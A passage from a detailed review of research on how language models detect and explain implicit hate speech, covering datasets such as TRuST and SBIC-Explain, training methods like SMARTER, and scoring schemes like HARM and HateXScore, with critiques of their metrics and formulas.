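The detection rate also covers only texts that the researchers had classified as hateful, so a model that flagged everything would score 100%. In a separate check of a sample of the subtlest texts, annotators could infer a hostile position from only 64%. Qwen3 flagged more than 92% when given the premise, which probably led it to flag many texts in which people saw nothing hostile.

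A reasoning model did not do better without this help. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, detected 10.7% of the subtlest texts, while the much smaller Gemma 3 4B detected 42.0%. But GPT-OSS-20B also detected fewer of the original hateful posts that the researchers had started with, 78.7% against Gemma's 97.4%, so its low score may only reflect a higher threshold for labeling text as hate speech. GPT-5 mini had the best result on the subtlest texts, 49.8%, and stronger models have come out since.

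### Inferences, knowledge or a different threshold

A model that mislabels an implicitly toxic text might have failed to draw an inference, or it might lack the social knowledge that the inference requires. It might also have interpreted the text correctly but applied a different threshold for toxicity than the annotators did. These problems need different remedies, and an F1 score doesn't distinguish between them.

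Missing knowledge is the explanation for the models' errors that has the least support in these studies. Chen and Wang's five steps contain no information about the comment being judged, apart from two stock examples of slang. When a model labeled a punning comment correctly because of the steps, it must already have known what the pun meant. Similarly, telling models which group a TRuST text concerned did not make them better at judging its toxicity. Some comments still seem beyond the models' understanding. All five of Chen and Wang's models failed on about 7.5% of the comments, and the preprint reports that these often involved a shift of perspective, such as men adopting a woman's point of view to mock women.

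There is more evidence for a mismatch in thresholds. TRuST's annotators saw no context, and their instructions told them to label a text non-toxic if it could easily be read as harmless. Under this rule, the sentence about the building should count as non-toxic, because nothing in it rules out trombone players. The models' prompt did not mention the rule, so a model could reason sensibly to the hostile reading and be marked wrong. RoBERTa could learn the annotators' habits from thousands of labels, which may be why such a small model did so well.

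Safety rules also raised the accuracy of all five of Chen and Wang's models, on average by about half as much as the five steps did. General principles don't help a model understand puns about beef, so the rules more likely changed what the models counted as toxic.

Missing inferences probably account for some of the rest. To measure how much, researchers could add premises to harmless texts as well as hostile ones. If a model flagged the sentence about the building when given the premise that immigrants make a building worse, but not when given the premise that trombone players are noisy, it would be using the premise to interpret the text. If it flagged both, adding a premise would have made it more likely to flag the text regardless of what the premise said.

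### Models that reason from a written policy

Much of the threshold problem arises because the model has to guess what standard the annotators or the platform intended. Some newer moderation models are given the rules instead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 in two sizes, is a version of GPT-OSS trained to work this way. A platform supplies its policy along with the text, and the model writes out its reasoning before returning a judgment. If the policy were TRuST's, it could include the rule about harmless readings, and a moderator could check whether the model's reasoning refers to that rule.

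OpenAI acknowledged at the release that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, which fits RoBERTa's result on TRuST. A policy can state that slurs are acceptable in quotation, but labels also show how annotators handle the thousands of cases the policy's writers did not anticipate.

Specialized moderation models do not necessarily perform better on subtle texts. Su and colleagues tested three small ones, including versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma, which detected an average of 17.8% of the subtlest texts. GPT-OSS-20B's poor result may not apply to gpt-oss-safeguard, which the study did not test, because its additional training was meant to make it follow policies more closely.

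### From HARE to SMARTER

Researchers can also train models on the reasoning. For *HARE* (2023), Yang and colleagues had a large language model write step-by-step reasoning that connected posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus and the Implicit Hate Corpus to the short implications annotators had written for them. Smaller models trained on this reasoning detected hate speech better than models trained on the annotators' implications alone. For *HateCOT* (2024), Huy Nghiem and Hal Daumé combined toxic posts from many sources with labels, definitions and machine-written explanations. They found that training a model on this collection first made it easier to adapt to a new dataset.

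*SMARTER* (Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé, 2025) builds on HateCOT to train models with few labeled examples. The models are Llama 3.1 8B and a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, both first trained on HateCOT.

In the first stage, each model learns from 16 to 256 posts per label, with explanations. It then writes new explanations for the same posts, one for the correct label and one for each incorrect label. For a hateful HateXplain post, it explains why the post is hateful, why it is merely offensive and why it is normal. The researchers pair the explanation for the correct label with each of the others and apply direct preference optimization, which trains the model to make the correct label's explanation more likely relative to the other one in the pair. A hundred HateXplain posts yield 200 pairs without further human labeling.

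In the second stage, each model learns from explanations that the other wrote for posts neither had seen.

The table compares the first stage, using 256 posts per label, with two alternatives. The scores are macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each label. "Latent Hate" and "Implicit Hate" are tasks from the Implicit Hate Corpus. The first is to decide whether a tweet contains explicit hate, implicit hate or neither, and the second is to identify which of the six kinds of implicit hate it contains.

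| Model and training | HateXplain | Latent Hate | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SMARTER | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| T5, SMARTER | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Llama, labels only, all training data | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| T5, labels only, all training data | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5-chat, no examples | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5-chat, examples in the prompt | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SMARTER used about 6% of the HateXplain training data, 7% for Latent Hate and 57% for Implicit Hate. It scored higher than full training on labels for Latent Hate but lower on the other two tasks. These percentages leave out HateCOT, which supplied many more labeled posts. The commercial models had at most a few examples to learn each dataset's conventions from, so their lower scores are weak evidence of how well they understand hate speech.

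On HateXplain, models trained without HateCOT reached 0.52. Training on HateCOT raised this to 0.58, and preference training raised it to 0.64. The gain from preference training may not come from the explanations, because the preferred and rejected responses also differ in their labels, and a model could improve just by learning to avoid the wrong ones. Comparing SMARTER with models trained only on labels doesn't show whether the explanations helped, because those models were trained on far more posts from each dataset. A better test would give two models the same few posts and the same pairs of right and wrong labels, but include the explanations for only one of them.

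The second stage helped only T5. After learning from Llama's explanations, T5 scored 0.66 on HateXplain, higher than either model had scored alone. Llama's score on HateXplain fell when it learned from T5's explanations. One possible reason is that Llama wrote better explanations, which human judgments only partly support. Crowd workers who compared the two models' explanations of 342 posts preferred Llama's for 73 of 98 normal posts but had no clear preference for offensive or hateful ones.

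*ToxiTrace* (2026) suggests that reasons can be useful in training even if the finished system never writes any. Training a small BERT-style classifier for Chinese text with contrasting pairs of reasons made it better at both labeling toxic texts and marking the toxic words.

### Reinforcement learning on memes

Reinforcement learning has produced one of the clearest gains from explaining first, though for memes instead of plain text. Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO-HM*, found that models which explained a meme before labeling it usually did worse than models trained to label it directly. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads both images and text, direct labeling reached an F1 of 75.0 out of 100 on a standard set of hateful memes, and explaining first reached 74.5 even after ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers then had the model study a policy manual and learn to identify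 types of attack and their targets before it practiced deciding whether a meme was hateful. They also rewarded it for being confident when it was right and penalized it for being confident when it was wrong. With this training, explaining first reached 81.1. This is consistent with the idea that models need to learn a platform's rules as well as how to reason, but the result may not apply to text, because a meme's meaning often depends on how its picture and caption interact.

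### Why a higher F1 does not mean better explanations

F1 is calculated from labels alone, so it does not measure the quality of the explanations. A model can also reach the right label through a poor explanation. In their preprint, Chen and Wang note that some of the machine-written chains skipped relevant wordplay or never properly explained the literal meaning, yet ended with the correct answer. They warn that training on such chains could have unknown effects. A developer could not filter these chains out by checking their labels, since the labels are correct.

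Nghiem and colleagues therefore checked the explanations separately, asking GPT-4o-mini whether each one logically supported the label the model had chosen. In every setting, GPT-4o-mini judged that more than 96% did. One of the researchers checked 150 cases by hand and almost always agreed with GPT-4o-mini (Cohen's kappa of 0.92).

This is good evidence that the explanations match the labels, but not that either is right. After the first stage, 97.5% of Llama's explanations on HateXplain supported its labels, but its F1 there was only 0.64. If a third of its labels were wrong, more than nine in ten of those wrong labels would still have come with a supporting explanation, even if every unsupportive explanation accompanied a wrong label. This is unsurprising, because SMARTER's first stage relies on the models' ability to argue for any label they are given. A moderator who read one of these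 explanations would get no warning that the label was wrong.

F1 and the agreement between a model's labels and explanations can also move in opposite directions. When T5 learned from Llama's explanations, its F1 on HateXplain rose, but the share of its explanations that supported its labels fell from 99.2% to 96.7%. The drop is small, and some of it comes from outputs that lacked a label or an explanation.

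Human ratings are consistent with this. In Mei and colleagues' study, annotators judged that all of the final model's explanations supported its decisions. But they found the explanations only moderately helpful for understanding why a meme was hateful or harmless, rating them 2.2 on average on a scale from 0 to 4. Explanations from a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning averaged 1.6, so the explanations improved along with the labels.

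None of these checks shows whether the explanation reflects how the model reached its label. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection*, Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) trained models on machine-written reasoning about memes and raised accuracy on the same set of hateful memes from a previous best of 79.9% to 82.0%. Other models had scored the training examples above 4 out of 5 on average for qualities that included "faithfulness," which in that study means that the reasoning sticks to what is visible in the meme. The researchers caution that the scores do not measure faithfulness to the model's internal reasoning.

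## How reward models score explanations of hateful posts

Training a model to write explanations can take many thousands of them, more than people can easily rate by hand, so researchers often use another model to score them. One option is a reward model, which learns from pairs of responses in which someone has picked the better one. It then scores new responses by predicting how much people would like them. Developers use these scores to train chatbots, which they want to be harmless as well as helpful, so the scores partly reflect how safe a response looks.

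This could cause trouble with explanations of hate speech. Here are two explanations of the sentence about the building, from the thread about immigrants:

- "The remark may rely on generalizations about a group of people."
- "The remark suggests that immigrants are bad neighbors and make a building worse."

The explanation that names immigrants is much more useful to a moderator, but it also repeats a hostile claim about them, so a scorer trained for general safety might give it a lower score. *HARM* (Vecchi, Britto and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this happens and introduces the Hate-Aware Reward Model (HARM), designed to correct it.

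### Why matching words is a poor substitute

Older automatic scores compare an explanation with a human-written reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the explanation's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is "Immigrants make buildings worse." The explanation "Immigrants make buildings better" shares three of its four words and gets a single-word score of 0.75, although it means the opposite. "Foreigners ruin any block they move into" shares no words and gets 0.

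*Chain of Explanation* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2022) compared automatic scores with human ratings of explanations for tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus. BLEU's single-word score had a rank correlation of 0.31 with ratings of informativeness and 0.15 with ratings of clarity. BLEURT, a trained model that compares meanings, did better, at 0.50 and 0.41. For explanations of answers about images, *e-ViL* (2021) found no automatic score with a correlation above 0.29 with human ratings.

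A model can also raise its BLEU score by repeating hints it was given. When Huang and colleagues told their best model which group a tweet targeted, its score rose from 45.5 to 61.8 out of 100. Some of that gain may reflect better explanations, but the reference explanation often names the group, so the model could have gained points by copying the name.

### How ArmoRM arrives at a score

Vecchi and colleagues tested two reward models, ArmoRM and URM, each with 8 billion parameters. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, which takes a request and a response as input and rates the response on 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence, truthfulness and safety. A small additional network uses only the request to determine how much each attribute counts.

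Wang and colleagues wanted safety to count heavily when a request could easily lead to an unsafe response, and much less when someone needs help with math. A request to explain a racist joke contains the joke, so safety may well count heavily even though the user only wants to know what is wrong with the joke.

### What each level of context adds

To study how context affects scores, Vecchi and colleagues created the SBIC-Explain dataset. They started with 30,899 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, about half of them offensive. The corpus's annotators had already recorded the posts' target groups and implied stereotypes. Four open models (Qwen3 14B, Phi-4, Falcon 3 10B and Gemma 3 27B) explained each post three times, with more human-supplied information each time, producing 370,788 explanations in total.

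One post is a joke in which Harvard rejects the writer, who goes to work in a coal mine, forgets to shower, visits Harvard again and gets in. The table summarizes what Falcon 3 wrote about it.

| Explanation | Information supplied | Content | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-only | The post | Not offensive, though it might seem to mock a rigorous admissions process | 0.1245 |
| Label | The post and whether it is offensive | Offensive because it suggests that poor hygiene helps people get into Harvard | 0.0971 |
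| Stereotype | The post, the label, the target group and the stereotype | Offensive because it implies that Black people get in without merit, and compares black skin to coal | 0.0039 |

Only the stereotype explanation interprets the joke correctly, but ArmoRM scored it far below the other two. A developer who used ArmoRM to choose among the three would tell moderators that the post is harmless.

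When a model is given a label without the reason for it, its explanation can criticize the wrong thing, as the label explanation does with the hygiene. Gemma 3 made a similar mistake with a joke about someone who paints a computer black to make it run faster and finds that it no longer works. The model was told only that the joke was offensive, and its explanation called the joke disrespectful to people with technical expertise.

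For inoffensive posts, the annotators had not written a stereotype, so the stereotype explanations had little to add to the label explanations.

### What people preferred

Vecchi and colleagues assumed that more context leads to better explanations and checked this on 200 posts. For each post, three crowd workers ranked three explanations, shown in random order, by how faithfully they explained the post. "Faithful" here means true to the post, not to the process that led the model to its answer. They discarded 257 of the 600 responses as careless, for example because the worker had finished faster than anyone could read the text. This left an average of 1.7 rankings per post, from 26 workers.

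The average rank, where 1 is best, was 2.18 for post-only explanations, 1.99 for label explanations and 1.82 for stereotype explanations. The overall difference is statistically significant but small. The workers preferred the stereotype explanation to the post-only one 61% of the time. They put all three in the expected order only 23% of the time, compared with 17% for random ranking.

On offensive posts, the label alone didn't help. Workers preferred the label explanation to the post-only one in 48% of cases, perhaps because so many label explanations resembled the one about hygiene.

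The next table compares the workers with the automatic scorers on offensive posts. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which the explanation with more context ranked higher.

| Scorer | Label over post-only | Stereotype over post-only | Stereotype over label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| ArmoRM | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| URM | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Language-model judges, average | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
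| HARM | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

ArmoRM and URM usually scored the stereotype explanation below the other two, while people usually preferred it. This is good evidence that the two reward models' scores are a poor measure of the quality of these explanations.

### Language models as judges

The judges were the same four models that had written the explanations. They rated each one from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and clarity, without writing any reasoning. Their accuracy was very low, mostly because of how the researchers counted ties. A comparison counted as correct only if the explanation with more context got a strictly higher rating, so a judge that gave every explanation a 4 would score 0.

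The results therefore don't show that the judges penalized stereotypes. Their ratings were also only weakly related to how offensive an explanation sounded. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately would show whether the judges favored some explanations or just failed to distinguish between them.

Coarse ratings caused a similar problem in *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (Huang, Kwak and colleagues, 2024), which compared a 2023 version of ChatGPT with trained raters. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low," ChatGPT's F1 for the informativeness of implicit-hate explanations was 0.97, but a simple baseline scored only 0.01 lower because the raters had rated nearly all of these explanations high. On the full scale, ChatGPT's ratings matched the raters' less closely for implicit hate than for logic or fact-checking.

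### Why the reward models mark these explanations down

Vecchi and colleagues attribute these scores to safety training. They ran the stereotype explanations through classifiers for offensiveness and sentiment and found that ArmoRM tended to give higher scores to text rated inoffensive (a correlation of 0.45) and lower scores to text rated negative (−0.40). URM showed a similar pattern.

They also rewrote some explanations by hand to remove the stereotypes, which raised ArmoRM's scores by a reported average of 37%. The paper prints four of these rewrites, with increases of 24%, 33%, 56% and 1,762%. The average seems to leave out the last one, whose original score was almost zero. The raw increases were between 0.02 and 0.04. In tests reported in *reward-lens* (2026), ArmoRM typically scored a better response 0.02 to 0.10 higher than a worse one, so removing the stereotypes had a modest effect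 by comparison.

Other research also suggests that reward models give low scores to the names of groups. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models, including ArmoRM and URM, score more than 7,000 answers to a question about the greatest thing, person or concept ever. Users of a website had ranked the same answers. The users ranked "Black people" around 200th, but its average rank among the models was 6,591. Christian and colleagues suspect that groups' names appear unusually often in the unsafe responses that reward models learn to reject. Their tests used very short answers, though, and a name can mean something quite different inside a full explanation.

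Newer reward models can also be sensitive to mentions of race or gender. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) found that one of them gave identical responses higher scores when the prompt mentioned a white person or a man.

Safety training may not fully explain these scores. Reward models often favor longer text, and the post-only explanations averaged about 119 words, compared with about 100 for the stereotype explanations. However, Wang and colleagues tried to remove this bias from ArmoRM. The explanations can also disagree about whether a post is offensive. In all four examples that Vecchi and colleagues print with three explanations each, the post-only explanation wrongly calls the post inoffensive or unlikely to offend, yet ArmoRM gave it the highest score.

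### How HARM works

HARM keeps ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores and learns a new way to combine them. It has two "experts," small sets of weights intended for offensive and inoffensive posts. Each expert multiplies every attribute score by a factor between 0 and 1, which lets it mostly ignore some attributes, and then adds up the results with its own weights. If the experts' totals are *s*₁ and *s*₂, the final score is

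R = β × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂)

where p₁ and p₂ add up to 1 and determine how much each expert counts, and β sets the overall scale. HARM calculates p₁ and p₂ from the attribute scores. In the main version, training also pushes them to match the annotators' offensiveness labels.

The researchers trained HARM on pairs of explanations using the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people would prefer explanation A to explanation B:

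P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

One post asks why paracetamol is white and answers, "Because they work." The stereotype explanation correctly identifies the implication that Black people don't work. The label explanation says that the joke implies that people of African descent are "white," which makes no sense. HARM gave the stereotype explanation 28.02 and the label explanation 31.08. The difference is −3.06, so

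P(stereotype over label) = 1 / (1 + e^3.06) ≈ 1 / 22.3 ≈ 0.045

HARM's scores therefore implied a probability of less than 5% that people would prefer the sensible explanation. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average of −log P over all pairs, where P is the predicted probability that people prefer the explanation that is supposed to win. For this pair, −log P would be about 3.1, compared with 0.69 for a pair with equal scores and almost 0 for a pair ranked correctly by a wide margin. HARM ranked the explanations of the Harvard joke correctly, with scores of 10.25, 14.53 and 26.49.

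HARM reproduced the expected order in about 80% of comparisons across offensive and inoffensive posts, compared with 52% for ArmoRM and 49% for URM. A version that learned one new weight per attribute instead of using two experts scored 75%, and so achieved about four-fifths of HARM's gain over ArmoRM.

### Is HARM better, or just trained for the test?

The researchers trained HARM on pairs in which the explanation with more context was always labeled as better, then tested whether it gave higher scores to explanations with more context. ArmoRM and URM had no such training, so HARM's better results are unsurprising. However, the best version of HARM was trained only on pairs of post-only and stereotype explanations and still did fairly well on pairs that included label explanations, so it had learned something more general than the comparison in its training data.

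However, HARM may have learned to reward explanations for sounding sophisticated rather than for being accurate. It gives a lot of weight to ArmoRM's ratings of coherence and complexity, and the stereotype explanations are slightly harder to read than the others. Vecchi and colleagues instead take this to mean that good explanations of hate speech need more complex language. HARM doesn't process the text of the post or the explanation, so an error can affect its score only by affecting ArmoRM's ratings.

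The researchers also tested HARM on Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments released by Jigsaw. HARM favored label explanations over post-only ones in 66% of cases, compared with 53% for ArmoRM. This test again treated the label explanation as the better one, although for offensive posts the crowd workers had been about as likely to prefer the post-only explanation.

Vecchi and colleagues acknowledge that people's preference for more context is noisy, and they describe the ordering as a way to probe one particular failure, not as error-free truth. They don't report how often HARM's rankings match the workers' rankings. HARM scored the stereotype explanation above the post-only one for 87% of offensive posts, and people preferred it for 60%. If both rates held for the same set of posts, HARM could match people's choices on anywhere from 47% to 73% of them. For ArmoRM, which scored the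 stereotype explanation higher for 34%, the range is 6% to 74%. A program that always chose the stereotype explanation would match people's choices on 60%.

More context can also make an explanation worse. In one post, a Hmong American tries to buy Pixar stamps, but a smiling clerk keeps offering Chinese New Year ones and says thank you in Chinese. The annotation included the stereotype that Asian people don't assimilate. Given that annotation, Falcon 3 wrote that the post perpetuates the stereotype, although the writer is plainly complaining about being stereotyped. ToxiREX's schema would have recorded that difference, because it includes whether the writer believes the claim. ArmoRM gave a higher score to the rewritten explanation, which calls the post a personal encounter that might involve cultural assumptions. The rewritten explanation is arguably more accurate, though the paper presents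 its higher score as an example of ArmoRM's bias.

### What independent evidence would look like

As the quickest check, Vecchi and colleagues could run HARM and ArmoRM on the existing data for the 200 posts and report how often each model agrees with the workers, separately for offensive and inoffensive posts. They could also report how often two workers agreed with each other, to show how much agreement to expect from a good scorer.

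Better human ratings would also help. In both studies by Huang and colleagues, crowd workers rating explanations agreed so little, with an alpha of about 0.14, that the researchers replaced them with trained research assistants. In the 2024 study, the assistants reached an alpha of 0.68 on human-written explanations of implicit hate. New raters should also get more neutral instructions. Vecchi and colleagues told workers that a faithful explanation points out the offensive content, "for example, a stereotype," which probably encouraged them to favor explanations that named a stereotype.

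The most informative test would separate being accurate from merely naming a stereotype. Researchers could give a model the wrong stereotype for a post, so that it writes an incorrect explanation that is just as detailed and offensive as the correct one. For the Harvard joke, the explanation might accuse the writer of implying that miners are lazy. A useful scorer would rate the correct explanation clearly higher. If HARM scored the two about the same, it would be rewarding explanations for mentioning any stereotype at all.

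## HateXScore and its four checks on an explanation

A reward model such as HARM learns from examples which explanations to prefer, so it can be hard to tell why it gave a particular score. *HateXScore* (Hu and Lee, 2026) instead bases its score on four explicit rules. An explanation should state a verdict, quote words that affected the model's prediction, name a protected group and keep these parts consistent with one another. The formulas use neither a reference explanation nor the dataset's label, so a model can score well even when its verdict disagrees with the label. Hu and Lee think such cases can reveal doubtful labels.

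### The four formulas

The hate-type check (HTC) is 1 if the explanation contains a conclusion such as "text is hateful" or "text is non-hateful," and 0 otherwise. It does not check whether the conclusion is correct.

Quotation faithfulness (QF) tests whether the quoted words mattered. Software finds the words that the explanation shares with the text, masks them and has the model judge the text again. Let *d* be the size of the resulting change in the model's probability that the text is hateful. Then

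QF = d for a hateful verdict

QF = 1 − d for a non-hateful verdict

An explanation that quotes nothing, or quotes the entire text, gets a QF of 0. For hateful verdicts, QF resembles comprehensiveness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when researchers delete the marked words, but QF ignores whether the confidence rises or falls. If masking a quotation raised the probability of a hateful verdict from 0.55 to 0.95, QF would still be 0.40, even though the quoted words were evidence against that verdict.

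Target-group identification (TGI) is 1 if any phrase of up to three words in the explanation appears on a list of protected groups. Users can choose a list based on the policies of Meta, YouTube or Twitter, or supply their own. Hu and Lee used a list based on the United Nations' description of the groups that hate speech targets. For hateful texts, their software also checks for grammatical signs that the explanation connects the group to the hateful content.

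The consistency check (CC) combines the previous two. It is 1 in only two cases:

- The verdict is hateful, QF is at least τ, and TGI is 1.
- The verdict is non-hateful, QF is below τ, and TGI is 0.

Hu and Lee set the threshold τ to 0.3. The final score is the plain average:

HateXScore = (HTC + QF + TGI + CC) / 4

### Scoring a hateful verdict

Suppose a model reads the sentence about the building in the thread about immigrants and gives a 0.90 probability that it is hateful. It explains: "The phrase 'one of them' treats immigrants as undesirable outsiders. The text is hateful." Masking "one of them" lowers the probability to 0.40, so QF is 0.5. "Immigrant" is on the UN list, so TGI is 1, and the explanation passes the consistency check:

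HateXScore = (1 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875

Hu and Lee describe the consistency check as a diagnostic rather than an independent contribution to quality, but it makes up a quarter of the score. A QF of 0.30 would have given a total of 0.825, while a QF of 0.29 would have given about 0.57, although the model's behavior would have been practically the same. Hu and Lee report that the models' ranking changes little for thresholds between 0.1 and 0.3.

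HateXScore can also give low scores to good explanations of the most blatant posts. Suppose a post contains two slurs and the explanation quotes one of them. Without the quoted slur, the other may keep the model almost as confident as before, say 0.95 instead of 0.98. QF is then 0.03, the explanation fails the consistency check, and the total is about 0.51.

### Scoring a non-hateful verdict

In the thread about trombone players, the model might give a probability of 0.10 and explain that "one of them" refers to trombonists, so the text is non-hateful. If masking the phrase lowers the probability to 0.05, QF is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, which is nearly perfect. But a non-hateful verdict passes the consistency check only if QF is below 0.3, so CC is 0. TGI is also 0, since no list protects trombonists:

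HateXScore = (1 + 0.95 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.49

Under the printed formulas, if the model had written only "The text is non-hateful," it would have scored 0 for quotation but passed the consistency check, for a total of 0.5. This is slightly higher than its score with the explanation.

This looks like a slip. Hu and Lee write that a non-hateful prediction should generally lack causal evidence of hate, which means *d* should be small. But QF already reverses the scale for non-hateful verdicts, so a small *d* makes QF large. If the consistency check used *d* directly, the trombone explanation would pass and score about 0.74.

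Even then, no non-hateful verdict could score above 0.75. It passes the consistency check only if the explanation names no protected group, so it can't also earn the points for naming one. This penalizes some of the most useful explanations. If a remark doesn't attack immigrants, a moderator reviewing it would want to read why, and that explanation has to mention immigrants.

An example in the paper's appendix follows the printed rule. A model labeled a demand for a 75% cut in immigration as non-hateful. In the discussion, the model's explanation scores 1 for quotation and 0 for both group and consistency, for a total of 0.5. In the accompanying table, it scores 0 for quotation and 1 for group. The two sets of scores conflict, but both fit the formulas.

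### Explanation scores and accuracy

Hu and Lee tested seven models on 15,965 texts from six datasets. They classed HateXplain and HateCheck as explicit hate, and the Implicit Hate Corpus and HASOC, a collection of hateful and offensive posts, as implicit. The other two datasets are ToxiCN, which is in Chinese, and KOLD, which is in Korean. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 8B, Qwen 7B, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Google's Gemma. Newer models have since overtaken all seven. The table shows the model with the highest explanation scores and one of the weakest.

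| Dataset | GPT-4o: HateXScore | Accuracy | F1 | Mistral 7B: HateXScore | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateXplain | 0.881 | 0.766 | 0.750 | 0.583 | 0.670 | 0.543 |
| HateCheck | 0.901 | 0.922 | 0.947 | 0.551 | 0.853 | 0.825 |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | 0.829 | 0.723 | 0.681 | 0.565 | 0.403 | 0.558 |
| HASOC | 0.832 | 0.562 | 0.320 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| ToxiCN | 0.906 | 0.686 | 0.629 | 0.548 | 0.653 | 0.700 |
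| KOLD | 0.942 | 0.741 | 0.657 | 0.411 | 0.552 | 0.470 |

High accuracy does not guarantee a high HateXScore. On HateCheck, Mistral chose the right label 85% of the time but had a low HateXScore, mainly because masking the words it quoted barely changed its predictions. Its QF there was 0.156, compared with 0.813 for GPT-4o. Qwen 7B had a higher HateXScore than Gemma 27B on all six datasets, although Gemma was more accurate on four of them.

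GPT-4o's scores fell only modestly from explicit to implicit hate. Its QF was 0.677 on both HateXplain and the Implicit Hate Corpus, but its TGI fell from 0.980 to 0.776, and its TGI on HASOC was only 0.527. GPT-4o seems to have had less trouble finding words to quote than naming whom they attacked. HTC, the check for a stated conclusion, barely distinguished the models on the English datasets. It was almost always 1 there because the prompt asked for a conclusion. It separated the models more in Korean, where Llama scored 0.466. That score doesn't show whether Llama left out its verdict or worded it in a way that the software missed.

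Hu and Lee also argue that larger models become more accurate without giving much better explanations. On HateXplain, QF was 0.294 for the smallest Gemma, 0.447 for the middle one and 0.365 for the largest. The accuracy evidence is less reliable, because the smallest model has a reported accuracy of 0.310 and a reported F1 of 0.556, and F1 can't exceed about 0.47 at that accuracy.

The largest gap between label accuracy and explanation score comes from a second run, in which the prompt included two examples. On HASOC, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 0.504 and an F1 of 0.057, but its HateXScore of 0.933 was the highest of any model on that dataset. If the F1 is for the hateful class, GPT-4o found only about 24 of the 807 hateful posts. HASOC also covers offensive language, so many of the posts GPT-4o missed may not have met the prompt's narrower definition of hate speech. Still, a developer who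 chose a moderation model by HateXScore alone could get one that flags almost nothing.

### Which formulas produced the scores?

Some of the published results can't have come from the printed formulas. On KOLD, GPT-4o's explanations named a listed group 99.7% of the time and passed the consistency check 98.0% of the time. Under the formula, an explanation that names a group can pass only if the verdict is hateful, so GPT-4o would have had to label at least 97.7% of the posts hateful. Half of KOLD's posts are not hateful, so GPT-4o's accuracy could be at most 52.3%, but the paper reports 74.1%.

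Using *d* in the consistency check would not resolve this contradiction. Perhaps the software gives non-hateful verdicts credit for correctly naming no group, which would also remove the 0.75 limit. The paper describes a codebase but gives no address for it, and its page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-processing research, lists no software. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers obtained probabilities from models that answer in sentences, although QF depends entirely on those probabilities. Until Hu and Lee release the code, anyone who reimplements HateXScore from the paper will probably get different scores, especially for non-hateful verdicts.

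### Agreement with human judges

For the human study, Hu and Lee sampled 600 of GPT-4o's explanations for HateXplain, the Implicit Hate Corpus and ToxiCN. Three people experienced in moderating hate speech judged whether each explanation quoted relevant text that influenced the prediction and whether it named the right group. The researchers converted QF to a yes or no using the 0.3 threshold and treated the software as a fourth annotator.

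| Judgment | Fleiss's kappa, three people | Fleiss's kappa, three people and the software |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.758 | 0.783 |
| Group | 0.731 | 0.746 |

Agreement rose slightly when the researchers added the software, so the software must have agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. The agreement figures are high for hate speech research, and they are good evidence that the software can recognize when a GPT-4o explanation includes a relevant quotation and names the right group.

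These results are not evidence that QF measures faithfulness, because people who read an explanation can judge only its plausibility. For non-hateful verdicts, the annotators' instructions even conflicted with the formula. Annotators were to give a 1 if the quotation directly affected the verdict, while QF is highest when masking the quotation changes nothing. The agreement is so high that the annotators were probably judging relevance instead.

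The study also didn't ask anyone to rate an explanation's overall quality. It therefore supports two of the four components for one model, but not averaging all four with equal weights.

### Doubtful labels and fluent mistakes

The annotators also decided whether each text was hateful, which let Hu and Lee examine cases where GPT-4o's verdict differed from the dataset's label. The annotators agreed with GPT-4o in 74.8% of these cases when HateXScore was above 0.5, and with the dataset in 77.3% when it was 0.5 or lower. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can flag labels that people should review. The paper doesn't report the number of conflicts, but GPT-4o's error rates on these datasets suggest there were between 140 and 190.

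If this result holds up, researchers could start with the high-scoring conflicts instead of rereading a whole dataset, and most of the labels they checked would turn out to be doubtful. But the annotators read GPT-4o's explanation and rated its quotation and target group before they judged the text, so the qualities that earned an explanation a high score may also have persuaded them to agree with it.

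The formulas suggest another possible cause. A hateful verdict with a good quotation and a named group scores well above 0.5, while a non-hateful verdict that names no group usually scores 0.5 or less. High-scoring conflicts would then mostly be posts that only GPT-4o considered hateful, and low-scoring conflicts would mostly be posts that only the dataset labeled hateful. If annotators considered three quarters of the disputed posts hateful regardless of score, they would side with GPT-4o on about 75% of the high-scoring conflicts and with the dataset on about 75% of the low-scoring ones, which is almost exactly what Hu and Lee found. The published scores don't consistently follow the formulas, so it is unclear whether this happened. Separate results for hateful and non-hateful verdicts would settle it.

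Some labels are certainly wrong, such as the non-hateful label on the post "hate white people" in the Implicit Hate Corpus. Gemma 9B called the post hateful, and Hu and Lee give the model's explanation a perfect score. This is their clearest example of a bad label, but by their formulas HateXScore would not have flagged it. The explanation quotes the entire post, so QF should be 0, the consistency check should fail, and the total should be 0.5.

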